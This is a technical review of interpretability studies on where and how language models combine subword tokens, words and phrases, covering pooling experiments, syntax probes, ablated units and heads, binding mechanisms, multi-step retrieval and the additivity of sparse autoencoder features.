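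Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, asked whether a simple rule predicts a word's vector from the vectors for its pieces. They took 3,432 English words that six models could represent either as one token or as two, such as "limit" and "li" + "mit". They ran the two pieces through a model separately, added the resulting vectors, and fitted a single rotation to turn such sums into whole-word vectors. They then tested, on words not used in the fitting, whether each rotated sum was closest to that word's own vector.

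Adding the vectors worked better than multiplying them or taking their difference, but how well the sum matched varied by model. The match was good throughout the network in Aya-expanse and Gemma 2, and weakened in later layers in Falcon and Qwen2.5. In Llama 3 and 3.1 it was moderate at the embedding layer and almost absent after that. When Llama processed the two pieces together, however, the match became high in the middle layers.

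Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that models have different ways of composing words. But the sums don't show that any model composes by addition. Once a model has processed "li" and "mit" together, the activation at "mit" may already represent "limit", and adding the activation at "li" may change it little. Addition also ignores order, so "mit" + "li" would give the same result as "li" + "mit". The match was better for words with meaningful parts, such as "hotpot" and "prepared", than for words without them, which suggests that the models use the parts' meanings to some extent.

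### Merging tokens inside the network

*Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) extended the question from words to phrases and from the early layers to the whole network. Its method, Constituent-Aware Pooling (CAP), replaces the activations of all the tokens in a constituent with one vector at a chosen layer, and the remaining layers process the shorter sequence. The researchers reason that merging the tokens should do little harm if the model has already formed a stable representation of the constituent.

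They tested eight models on three tasks from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them. In each task the model has to continue a prompt with a single token:

- **Definitions:** "<definition> is called a". For a definition of a dog, the answer is "dog".
- **Synonyms:** "happy is a synonym of", where the answer is "joyful".
- **Broader terms:** "cat is a type of", where the answer is "animal".

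The analysis included only examples that the unaltered model got right, so accuracy before pooling is 100 per cent by construction. These were a minority of the examples; Llama3-8B, for instance, got 25 per cent of the definitions right.

Suppose the prompt is "A domesticated mammal is called a" and the tokeniser splits only "mammal", into "m", "amm" and "al". The prompt then has eight tokens, and pooling the three pieces leaves six. If the pieces' activations at the chosen layer are (1, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 7), the four versions of CAP produce the following vectors.

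| Pooling method | What it does | Vector for "mammal" |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | averages the activations | (2, 3) |
| Sum | adds them | (6, 9) |
| Maximum | takes the largest value of each coordinate | (3, 7) |
| Last token | keeps only the activation at "al" | (2, 7) |

This is word-level pooling. In phrase-level pooling, a parser first divides the prompt into phrases, so "A domesticated mammal" might become a single vector.

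In one example, Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly completed "lacking embellishment or ornamentation is called a" with "plain". After word-level pooling at layer 8, it produced "ornament", nearly the opposite.

The next table shows the percentage of previously correct definitions that four of the models lost under word-level pooling. The table gives depth as a share of each model's layers.

| Model and method | 1% depth | 25% depth | 75% depth | 100% depth |
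|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, mean | 24.99 | 5.87 | 3.40 | 1.77 |
| Llama3-8B, last token | 99.97 | 94.57 | 60.40 | 8.41 |
| Gemma-2B, mean | 23.51 | 16.20 | 31.03 | 10.61 |
| Gemma-2B, last token | 98.46 | 88.50 | 62.65 | 8.27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mean | 12.27 | 8.59 | 4.00 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, last token | 14.94 | 17.89 | 5.30 | 0.54 |
| GPT2-large, mean | 9.15 | 4.94 | 2.62 | 0.12 |
| GPT2-large, last token | 23.10 | 19.43 | 6.31 | 0.75 |

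Losses were much higher on the other two tasks. With mean pooling at a quarter of its depth, Llama3-8B lost 84 per cent of its synonyms and 77 per cent of its broader terms. Phrase-level pooling was also far more harmful. At the same depth, GPT2-large lost 78 per cent of its definitions and Qwen2.5-3B lost 90 per cent. The results for Llama and Gemma were so poor that the paper leaves them out.

Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models compose meaning across the depth of the network rather than at any particular layer. They suggest that the training objective encourages models to delay composition. An earlier version, *Interpreting token compositionality in LLMs* (2024), made the stronger claim that no specific layer integrates tokens into unified representations of meaning.

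### What the losses can show

The mean-pooling results for definitions are compatible with early word assembly. Llama3-8B lost a quarter of its answers when the researchers merged each word's tokens at the start, before the model could assemble them, but only 6 per cent when they did so a quarter of the way through. But the 6 per cent loss may understate the damage, because pooling changes nothing in a prompt whose words are all single tokens. In Qwen's definitions, pooling removed only 3 per cent of tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so many prompts were probably unaffected. If pooling changed a quarter of the prompts, a 6 per cent loss overall would be a 24 per cent loss among those prompts.

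The last-token results seem to be stronger evidence against early assembly in some models than in others. If the activation at "al" already represented "mammal", discarding "m" and "amm" should be harmless. Aljaafari and colleagues write that last-token pooling produced early losses of over 90 per cent across models, which they take as a challenge to the common assumption that the last token collects the meaning of the earlier ones. But when they pooled only the words in definitions, only Llama and Gemma had losses that high, while GPT-2 and Qwen lost less than 25 per cent.

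A loss of 99.97 per cent also implies that pooling altered almost every prompt, which is surprising if it merged only words that had been split into several tokens. Llama3 and Qwen2.5 seem to split words about equally often, since almost the same number of WordNet definitions had single-token answers in each (14,991 and 14,927). Yet pooling removed about 10 per cent of the tokens in Llama's definitions, compared with 3 per cent in Qwen's.

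One possible explanation is the marker that Llama's tokeniser normally puts at the start of a text. Transformers often attend heavily to the first token, whatever it is. If CAP grouped this marker with the first word, last-token pooling would delete it from every prompt, and the model could fail for reasons unrelated to composition. Repeating the experiment with the marker kept separate would show whether this is the cause.

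The synonym and broader-term tasks have a simpler problem. Their prompts contain only one informative word, so if pooling damages that word, the rest of the prompt can't make up for it. A definition usually has several informative words. The researchers similarly attribute the high losses to a lack of redundancy in the context.

Phrase-level pooling has a different flaw, clearest at the last layer. Qwen2.5-3B lost 62 per cent of its definitions with mean pooling there, although it had almost no composing left to do, but only 2 per cent with last-token pooling. This is probably because the model predicts its answer from the activation at the final token, the "a" in "is called a". Mean pooling averages that activation with the rest of its phrase, which directly changes the prediction, whereas last-token pooling leaves the activation intact. Some of the harm at earlier layers may have the same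 cause. Parser errors are a less likely explanation, since the parser correctly identified about 96 per cent of top-level phrases in a separate test.

Even when pooling avoids the final token, averaging can mix up words that were stored correctly at each token. Suppose the activation at each token stores that word in a "current word" role and the word before it in a "previous word" role. In "law school", the activation at "law" has "law" as the current word, and the activation at "school" has "school" as the current word and "law" as the previous one. If "law" is (1, 0) and "school" is (0, 1), a later layer that unbinds the current word from the average of the two activations gets (½, ½), a blend of both words, and it would get the same blend for "school law". McCoy and colleagues' best role scheme for GPT-OSS also used roles that depended on the current token, so this blending is a realistic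 possibility.

Maximum pooling is even harder to interpret. It takes the largest value of each coordinate, so its result depends on the residual stream's axes, which are arbitrary.

A fairer test would replace the pieces with a vector that the model produces. Many words, such as those on the list Peng and colleagues compiled, can be represented as either one token or several. Researchers could run the same prompt with "limit" as a single token, save its activation at each layer, and substitute it for the activations of "li" and "mit" at that layer. If the model still gave the right answer, the layers after the substitution would need only the whole word.

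### Three controls

Aljaafari and colleagues considered the possibility that pooling does harm simply by producing activations unlike any the model normally has. They ran three variations on the definition task:

- **Random groups:** they merged random sets of tokens instead of the tokens in a word.
- **Rescaled vectors:** they adjusted the length of each merged vector to match the original activations.
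- **Repeated vectors:** they put a copy of the merged vector at every position in the word, so that the sequence kept its original length.

The table shows accuracy in fine-tuned versions of three models, averaged over the four pooling methods.

| Model and depth | Words | Random groups | Rescaled vectors | Repeated vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-large, 25% | 92.3 | 37.0 | 95.0 | 9.7 |
| GPT2-large, 75% | 96.7 | 77.9 | 96.6 | 6.2 |
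| Gemma-2B, 25% | 67.4 | 23.8 | 58.5 | 21.2 |
| Gemma-2B, 75% | 80.5 | 48.0 | 80.0 | 32.0 |
| Llama3-3B, 25% | 68.9 | 39.0 | 67.1 | 3.0 |
| Llama3-3B, 75% | 85.1 | 77.1 | 82.9 | 5.4 |

Merging random groups of tokens always did more harm than merging words. At a quarter of its depth, GPT2-large kept 92 per cent of its answers when the researchers merged words and 37 per cent when they merged random groups. The researchers infer that the losses from ordinary CAP reflect sensitivity to linguistic structure and are not a side effect of unusual activations. The comparison is also evidence that the model processes words as units. If a model kept every token separate until late in the network, merging the pieces of one word should be about as harmful as merging unrelated tokens.

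The comparison doesn't rule out side effects, because both kinds of merging could produce unusual activations, and random merging also mixes unrelated information. Some of the difference may come from the final token, if the random groups could include it.

Rescaling the merged vectors made little difference in most cases, so their length is probably not the main problem. This is expected, because each layer in these models normalises its input before using it, which removes most of the effect of length. Normalisation also explains why mean and sum pooling, which give vectors of different lengths in the same direction, had almost identical effects at the last layer.

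The repeated vectors did the most harm, reducing accuracy to between 3 and 32 per cent. The researchers infer that models rely on detailed features of individual tokens. But a sequence with repeated vectors contains all the information in the ordinary pooled sequence. The additional loss of accuracy, which was 80 percentage points in Llama3-3B at three-quarters of its depth, must therefore come from the model's inability to process such an odd sequence. Since repeating vectors can do this much harm without removing any information, the harm from ordinary pooling is weak evidence that the model has not yet formed a word.

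### Why late pooling does less harm

In most of the models, losses shrink steadily with depth. They would shrink even if the model never combined the pieces of a word, so the trend doesn't show that composition is gradually nearing completion. After the last layer, the model predicts from the final token alone, so merging the pieces of an earlier word can't affect the answer. Shortly before the last layer, merging can disrupt only the few layers that remain. The random groups show the same trend, although there is no reason to think the model composes random tokens into units. Merging them in Llama3-3B left 39 per cent of answers correct at a quarter of its depth and 77 per cent at three-quarters.

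The same difficulty affects other measurements of depth. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) measured how much of a model's behaviour a first-order account, in which each feature contributes separately, left unexplained. The unexplained share fell from early to late layers in eight of nine comparisons for the features, and also in eight of nine for randomly rotated axes, so part of the trend comes from the shorter computation that remains rather than from later features being more compositional. At matched layers, the features left less unexplained than the random axes in all 33 comparisons. For CAP, too, the useful measure is the gap between real constituents and random groups at the same depth, which the table above gives at only two depths.

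Gemma-2B is an exception to the trend. With mean pooling it lost 24 per cent of its definitions at the first layer, 16 per cent at a quarter of its depth and 31 per cent at three-quarters. The computation remaining after pooling can't explain a loss that grows with depth, so Gemma may use separate word pieces in its later layers. But the rise almost disappeared after fine-tuning, when Gemma lost 14 per cent at a quarter of its depth and 15 per cent at three-quarters, and the synonym and broader-term tasks showed no rise. The researchers suggest that Gemma's large vocabulary divides text more finely, but a larger vocabulary should normally divide it less finely, and Gemma had more single-token answers than Llama (24,831 against 14,991).

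### Are larger models more fragile?

Aljaafari and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to pooling, but their results for mean pooling at a quarter of each model's depth are mixed.

| Family | Definitions lost, smallest model to largest |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | small 2.74%, large 4.94% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B 4.21%, 1.5B 4.45%, 3B 8.59% |
| Llama3 | 3B 8.08%, 8B 5.87% |

The claim holds for Qwen and GPT-2 here but is reversed for Llama, and the smaller Llama model also did worse at the other three depths. On the other tasks, the claim fails for GPT-2 as well. At three-quarters of their depth, under mean pooling, GPT2-small lost 94 per cent of its synonyms and GPT2-large lost 28 per cent.

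Each model also had its own test set, made up of the examples it could answer. Qwen2.5-3B answered 13 per cent of the definitions correctly, and the 0.5B version answered 8 per cent. The definitions that only the larger model could answer are probably harder, and correct answers to harder definitions may be easier to disrupt. Testing both models on the definitions that both could answer would remove this bias.

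Larger models are much better at building words from unfamiliar pieces. When Yang and colleagues presented science questions one character at a time, Qwen2.5 lost 24.5 points of accuracy with 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 with 3 billion and 2.3 with 7 billion. Gemma 2 lost 33.7 points with 2 billion and 3.5 with 9 billion. These results make it unlikely that larger models are generally worse at forming words, although splitting words is not the same as merging them.

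### Grammar in the middle layers

Sentence structure seems to appear in later layers than words do. In the Polar Probe experiments, syntax was most readable at layer 16, half to two-thirds of the way through the network. *Derivational Probing* (2025) shows more clearly when syntax first becomes available in BERT. At each layer, its probe read a weighted average of the activations from the embedding up to that layer, so it could still use information from earlier layers. The share of correct links stopped improving around the middle layers, and improved slightly more slowly in BERT-large than in BERT-base. The later layers therefore add little to the parse tree that this probe can detect.

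On this view, composition is spread over depth because larger units take more layers to build. That fits the conclusion of Aljaafari and colleagues that no single layer does all the composing, but each stage of composition could still be confined to a few layers. Pooling at four depths can't distinguish such a sequence of stages from a process in which every layer contributes a little to every constituent.

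It is less clear that the middle layers replace information about words with information about meaning. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) built a vector for a whole text from each layer and found that information about individual words was hardest to recover in the middle of the network. But scores on tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same also typically dipped in the middle layers and recovered near the end, when they should have risen if composed meaning had replaced the information about words. Models trained specifically to produce text vectors didn't show the dip, but their scores improved little until later layers.

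The adjective-noun probes that Dhar and colleagues trained mostly did best in middle layers. Unless the probes merely learned a label for each adjective, these layers may contain composed information that is hard to extract from a single vector for the whole text.

### Abstract patterns in the middle layers

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, make a stronger case for localisation in the middle layers. They recorded the size of each attention head's output at every step as models solved ten school maths problems. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information about the next step the two sizes gave only when combined, and how much each gave alone. In Qwen3-8B, the heads that mostly gave joint information, which they call composition-oriented, were concentrated in the middle layers, while heads that mostly preserved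 existing information were more common near the beginning and end.

Composition in this sense is a statistical relationship between heads, and two heads could score highly without combining any words. The exact pattern also depended on what the researchers measured. When they used only the feed-forward networks, the composition score rose more gradually with depth.

Another of their experiments is closer to compositional structure. They gave the model sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which share the pattern ABBA but no words. They trained a probe to identify patterns in one vocabulary and tested it on the other. It did best in the middle layers, where the visible word itself was harder to decode. The probe's input was only what each layer added to the residual stream, so information carried forward unchanged from earlier layers can't explain the result. An ABBA pattern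 is far simpler than a sentence, but recognising it requires information about the arrangement that is independent of the words.

Zhang and colleagues also removed heads from Gemma3-12B and measured its accuracy. Accuracy fell most when they removed the composition-oriented heads first, less when they removed heads at random, and least when they removed the information-preserving heads first. They report the same general patterns in five models from three families. This is better evidence of a specialised stage than the probes alone, but it concerns mathematical reasoning and does not show whether the same heads combine an adjective with its noun.

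### Two peaks for one concept

If early layers mostly handle words and later ones handle combinations of words, a concept such as credibility might appear twice, first as a response to words like "reliable" and then as a judgement about what a whole passage conveys. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) tested this idea using seven concepts and 35 models, measuring how well the activations at each layer separated texts that expressed a concept from texts that didn't. Separation often peaked at more than one depth.

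Henry predicted that the direction separating the texts at the shallow peak would resemble the embeddings of related words, and the direction at the deep peak would resemble them less. Across 34 combinations of concept and model, the cosine similarity was about 0.02 at both peaks, with no significant difference (*p* = 0.82).

A similarity of 0.02 is also about what two random directions would have in these spaces, so the test found no sign of individual words at either depth. This result fails to support the prediction, but it is only weak evidence against it. Henry calls the test small and exploratory, and notes that the shallow direction could depend on particular words without pointing towards their embeddings, because several layers have already transformed those embeddings. The test also did not directly measure composition at the deep peak.

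The directions at the two peaks differed, with average similarities between 0.12 and 0.41 depending on the concept. The model may have two separate features for a concept, or one whose direction gradually rotates. Henry suggests blocking attention between tokens as one way to follow this up. If that weakened the deep separation much more than the shallow one, it would be evidence that only the deep one depends on combining words.

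## Whether identifiable parts of the network do the combining

Experiments on depth show roughly which layers of a model combine words, but not which components within those layers do so. A single layer of a large model contains dozens of attention heads and thousands of neurons, and perhaps only a few of them matter for any one kind of combination. Researchers have looked for those few by isolating components, removing them and patching their activations.

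### Subnetworks for separate subroutines

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) asked whether a network trained on a task with two components solves them separately. In one task, the network is given four images, each showing two shapes, and has to pick the odd one out. In three images, one shape is inside the other and touching it. In the fourth, one or both conditions fail. The network could detect "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results, or it could learn a single template for "inside and touching".

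The test has three steps:

1. Train the network on the full task and freeze its weights.
2. Find a small set of weights that can detect "inside" by itself. To do this, train a mask that keeps or removes each weight, with a penalty for every weight it keeps.
3. Test this subnetwork on images where only "inside" identifies the odd one out, and on images where only "touching" does. Then delete the subnetwork from the full network and run both tests again.

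If the network has separate parts, the subnetwork should do better on "inside" than on "touching", and the network without it should do the reverse. If the network uses a single template instead, each version should do equally well on both tests.

The researchers also tested a four-layer version of BERT on sentences. In one task, the rule was that the subject and the verb must both be singular, so "the picture by the ministers interest people" breaks it. They used one mask to look for weights that detect the subject's number and another to look for weights that detect the verb's. Most of the results, for both images and sentences, fit the prediction for separate parts. Pretraining on text made the separation more consistent in BERT, but pretraining on images did not do the same for the image networks.

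There were exceptions. One image network seemed to detect "touching" with a small subnetwork but to implement a rule about number more diffusely. A vision transformer never learned the tasks well enough to be included. Three sets of results, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from those for networks with random weights. The comparison with random weights is important because choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training, so the mask may create a detector the network did not have.

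Even the clear results locate only the inputs to the combination. One set of weights detects "inside" and another detects "touching", but the test does not cover the part that checks whether both are true. It also does not show that a network reuses its subnetworks. Lepori and colleagues cite Csordás and colleagues, who found that subnetworks for one portion of SCAN, the test with commands such as "run twice and jump", often failed on other portions.

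### Units and heads for syntax

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for small sets of units in seven language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Each unit was a single coordinate of the residual stream. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they compared activations at the last token of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and selected the 1 per cent of units that best distinguished them. When they repeated the selection on different sentences, between 63 and 95 per cent of the selected units were the same.

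Setting these units to zero lowered the models' accuracy on new sentence pairs by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points for random units. The drop varied widely between models. Gemma-3-4B lost 20.9 points and Mistral-7B lost 12.7, but DeepSeek-7B lost only 0.8.

Related kinds of grammar shared more units than other kinds did. Agreement between a subject and its verb, between a determiner and its noun ("these dogs"), and between a word like "herself" and the noun it refers to shared 15 to 23 per cent of their selected units. They shared only 6 to 8 per cent with other kinds of grammar. No unit was among the top 1 per cent for all 67 phenomena, so the models do not seem to have a single set of units for all grammar.

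The selected units may not be the ones that work out a sentence's structure. They respond differently to correct and incorrect sentences, so they might register an error that other parts of the model have already detected. The method also tests only single coordinates, so it could miss a grammatical feature whose direction spans many of them.

In a conference poster, *Sparse Computational Components Contribute Disproportionately to Hierarchical Processing in Language Models*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect from fewer units. They used Chinese text with a controlled rhythm of phrases and sentences and selected units whose activity followed that rhythm. They also checked that the units tracked depth in the syntactic tree after controlling for length. In Llama 2, 0.39 per cent of units qualified, and in Llama 3, 0.37 per cent. Removing them reduced reading comprehension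 almost to chance, whereas removing random units from the same layers did no significant harm.

This is good evidence that the units are important, but reading comprehension requires much more than syntax. Measuring the loss on tasks with little hierarchical structure, such as recalling a single word or continuing a simple list, would help to show whether the units deal specifically with syntax. If the models also failed at these tasks, the units would probably have a more general function.

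Attention heads are natural candidates for combining words, because they alone move information between tokens. Earlier work had identified four heads in GPT-2 small that usually attend from a verb to its subject. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested whether the model depends on these heads. They used 48 sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", which can continue with "blooming" if the subject is the flower or "made" if it is the bed. At the verb, they forced all four heads to attend only to "bed".

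A score of 1 means the model's preference matches its behaviour when the flower is the only noun, and 0 means it matches its behaviour when the bed is the only noun. The average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still treated the flower as the subject. This drop was not significantly larger than the drop from redirecting four random heads. A second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words, did show a significantly larger effect.

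Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject may also reach the verb through other heads, and that the four heads might have mattered early in training and kept their attention patterns afterwards. Either way, a head that attends to the subject is not necessarily the part that identifies it for the rest of the model.

Whole heads may also be the wrong parts to look for. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divided the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simpler pieces. They wrote each weight matrix approximately as a sum

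*W* ≈ *u₁v₁ᵀ* + *u₂v₂ᵀ* + … + *u_nv_nᵀ*

where each piece detects one direction, *v*, in its input and writes another, *u*, to its output. They trained the pieces so that the model needs as few as possible for any given text, and so that removing any combination of the others changes its output little. Some of the resulting pieces in the attention layers span several heads but still have an interpretable function. A computation could therefore look distributed over heads and be localised in a few pieces of this kind. Applying the method to sentences like those of Timkey and Linzen would show whether the same is true of finding a verb's subject.

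### How a model retrieves what belongs together

Researchers have a more detailed account of how language models track which things go together. If a text says "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model has to bind Ann to pie to answer "Who loves pie?". According to *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), Feng and Steinhardt were probably the first to propose, in 2023, that models give the members of a group, such as Ann and pie, the same internal tag. Later studies proposed that the tag records whether the group came first, second and so on.

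Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models use order together with two other kinds of information:

- The *positional mechanism* retrieves the answer from a group's place in the list, such as "the second group".
- The *lexical mechanism* retrieves it from the word in the question, such as "the group that contains Ann".
- The *reflexive mechanism* uses a pointer to the answer word itself.

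A decoder-only model needs something like the reflexive mechanism, even though it seems circular, because tokens can't attend to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" cannot record that Tim loves tea. If the question is "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't search for a name marked with "tea". An earlier step must use "tea" to find a pointer to "Tim", which a later step follows.

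All three mechanisms normally give the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched an activation between two texts designed to make them disagree:

- **Original:** a list that pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, in that order, followed by a question about what Tim loves.
- **Source of the patch:** a list that pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, followed by a question about what Ann loves.

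The researchers ran the model on the second text, saved the activation at the last token, and inserted it at the last token of the first text. The model's answer indicated what the activation contained.

| Information in the patched activation | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| The second group (positional) | jam |
| The group containing "Ann" (lexical) | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | pie |
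| Nothing that affects the answer | tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous, because the patch might contain the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. The researchers therefore replaced "pie" in the second text with "cod", a word that does not appear in the original text. A patch containing the answer should make the model output "cod", but a pointer would have no "cod" to point to in the original text. Patching the last layer before retrieval did not make the model output "cod", but patching one layer later did. This suggests that the earlier activation held a pointer and the later one held the answer.

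In gemma-2-2b-it, a small model from Google, the information used for retrieval was at the last token in layers 16 to 18. In a list of 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer almost completely when the relevant group was first or last, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour when it was in the middle. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, as if the model encoded the position only roughly. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise. When each group had three members, the model used mainly the lexical mechanism if the answer came last in its group and the reflexive mechanism if it came first.

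The researchers combined the three mechanisms into one formula. If the patched activation points to groups *i_P*, *i_L* and *i_R* by position, word and pointer, the score for the answer in group *i* is

*Y_i* = *w_P* · *N*(*i*; *i_P*, *σ*²) + *w_L* · [*i* = *i_L*] + *w_R* · [*i* = *i_R*]

*N* is a bell curve centred on group *i_P*, and each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The curve's width, *σ*, depends on the position, and the weights *w_L* and *w_R* depend on the group they refer to. The formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, on a scale where 1 means two distributions are identical. The paper calls this 95 per cent agreement, but it is not the share of predictions that were correct. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly below the 0.50 scored by treating every group as equally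 likely.

The formula describes averages over many patches and covers only the choice among words in the list. Within those limits, the evidence for a mixture is strong. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The balance changed when they put unrelated sentences between the groups. As the added text approached 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise, which may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

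The location is narrow in both layers and token positions, partly because of the architecture. The model predicts the next word from the last token, so anything that affects the answer must eventually reach it. The information that connects Ann with ale is at earlier tokens, and the last token's activation contains what the model needs to find it. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) similarly found that models reread a binding from its source when a question requires it, and do not keep it in a persistent slot. The retrieval step is therefore more localised than the stored information. This resembles McCoy and colleagues' finding that changing a word's role in GPT-OSS often takes edits at several tokens.

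Models may also store bindings where they can make little use of them. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that one activation can describe both the current entity and the previous one, in largely orthogonal directions. The models used the information about the previous entity in only limited ways. They also did poorly on a task that seems to require several bindings at one token, although newer frontier models could do it.

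### Two-step questions

Retrieving a stored pair is simpler than computing something new from an intermediate result. To find the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear*, one can first identify the director, Martin Scorsese, and then recall that he was born in 1942. If *f* maps a film to its director and *g* maps a person to a birth year, the answer for a film *x* is *g*(*f*(*x*)). Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, asked whether models compute *f*(*x*) as an intermediate step.

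They tested 18 such tasks, including facts, arithmetic and translation. Their prompts gave ten examples of inputs and answers without naming the two steps, so that the wording would not encourage the model to do them separately. They then looked for the intermediate answer using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to activations from earlier layers. This ranks every token by how strongly the activation points towards it at each layer. The intermediate answer scores 1 if it ranks first and 0.1 if it ranks tenth.

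Llama 3 3B seemed to use two routes. When it translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite usually appeared in its activations before the Spanish answer. For "bogus", the steps would be "authentic" and then "auténtico". When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name almost never appeared, even though the model got the final answer right and could answer both steps separately. Across all the tasks with enough correct answers, 82 per cent of examples had an intermediate score either below 0.1 or of at least 0.5, so relatively few were in between.

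The geometry of the model's vectors predicted which route it used. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick tested how well a single shift could take the embedding of an input to the output vector for its final answer, like the shift from "man" to "woman" in word2vec. The better this worked, the weaker the trace of the intermediate answer was. This relationship accounted for 65 per cent of the variation between tasks in Llama 3 3B, and 66 per cent on average across the models tested. They suggest that models may answer directly when training has given them a simple mapping from input to answer, and compose the steps otherwise.

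This correlation is based on only 12 tasks, because Llama answered too few examples correctly in the other six. It also depends on how the intermediate answer is decoded, and with a different method the geometry accounted for only 30 per cent of the variation. The direct route is harder to establish than the compositional one, because the model might represent the director in a form that neither method can detect.

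Patching provides some evidence that the model uses the intermediate answers that do appear. The researchers took an activation from a run in which the model was finding the German for one word's opposite and inserted it into a run in which it was finding the Spanish for another word's opposite. If the activation contained the first word's opposite in English, the second run should translate that opposite into Spanish. The score for this Spanish translation rose by 0.20, though neither task called for it. The score for the German answer also rose, by 0.24, so the activation probably contained information about the German task or its answer too. The original Spanish answer's score fell by 0.95, far more than either rise, which suggests that much of the patch's effect was disruption.

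The patch had smaller effects on examples without a trace of the intermediate answer, which supports the distinction between the two routes. But the compositional route was not much more reliable than the other. The strength of the trace accounted for only 22 per cent of the variation in accuracy between tasks. Clear traces also appeared in some cases where the model gave the wrong final answer, so the presence of an intermediate result does not guarantee that later layers will use it correctly. The film example is a bigger problem for locating composition, because a task that people would divide into two steps may have no separate first step in the model.

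### Whether the effects of features add up

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to divide a model into parts. They rewrite an activation as a sum of features, but the features' effects on the output need not add up, because later layers are nonlinear. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* tested whether the combined effect of several features equals the sum of their separate effects.

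For each prompt, the researchers selected the 16 most active features in one activation *h*. They removed different subsets of these features and ran the rest of the model on

*h* − (*z_i d_i* summed over the removed features)

where *d_i* is the direction of feature *i* and *z_i* is its strength. They then fitted a formula that gives each feature a fixed effect on the output and measured how much of the variation this formula left unexplained.

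Suppose there are only two features, and the model's preference for the right answer is 0 with neither, 2 with only the first and 1 with only the second. If the effects add up, the preference with both is 3. If it is 5 instead, the features have an additional joint effect of 2, and the best formula that only adds separate effects leaves about 7 per cent of the variation unexplained.

The unexplained share was often small, with a median of 2.2 per cent for subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B. When the researchers instead divided the same total contribution into 16 directions, each a random mixture of the original features, the unexplained share rose to 12 per cent. The original features did better than the random mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and task, so their advantage does not come only from the part of the activation they occupy or from the layers that follow.

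Adding a term for each pair of features improved predictions in all 18 cases. The improvement was larger in a test of steering, in which researchers add features to an activation to change the model's answers. With 16 features in Llama-3.1 8B, the features' separate effects left 64 per cent of the variation unexplained, and adding the pair terms reduced this to 39 per cent. Features that combine simply in normal activations may therefore combine less simply during steering. The size of the change may be one reason, because halving the amount removed in the first experiment usually made the effects closer to additive.

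These results support treating the features as useful parts. But if the effects of two features simply add up, later layers are not making the effect of one depend on the other. A model needs this kind of dependence to compute −6 × 3, for example, because the effect of −6 must change with the number it is multiplied by. The joint effects that an additive formula cannot explain may therefore be more relevant to how a model combines information than the separate effects it explains well.

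A feature may also be built from simpler parts. Even if the effects of two echo features, such as "dog" as subject and "dog" as object, add up exactly, we could not tell from this that the model builds both from the same word vector.

### Redundancy and compensation

If two parts of a model do the same job, an ablation experiment that removes only one of them can miss that the model uses it. Other parts may also change what they do after the removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, so the models had not learned to compensate simply from practice with missing parts.

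*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation for individual heads. The researchers calculated how much each head's output directly raised the score of the correct next token, then replaced that output with the head's output on another text and measured how far the score fell. If a head contributes 2 points but removing its contribution lowers the score by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up the other 1.5. The model compensated for many heads in later layers, but usually only partly.

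A small effect is hard to interpret because other parts of the network can compensate for a change. Timkey and Linzen's modest result could mean that the four subject-verb heads do little, that other heads always carry the same information, or that later parts of the network repair the damage. Redirecting the four heads while holding later heads at their original outputs would help distinguish repair from the other two explanations.

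### When part of an activation does more than the whole

Patching a subspace can produce effects that the model would never produce by itself, even though it seems more precise than patching a whole activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between two texts but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is zero for both texts.

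| | First coordinate (no effect) | Second coordinate (affects output) |
|---|---|---|
| Text A | 1 | 0 |
| Text B | −1 | 0 |
| B after patching the whole activation from A | 1 | 0 |
| B after patching only along the diagonal | 0 | 1 |

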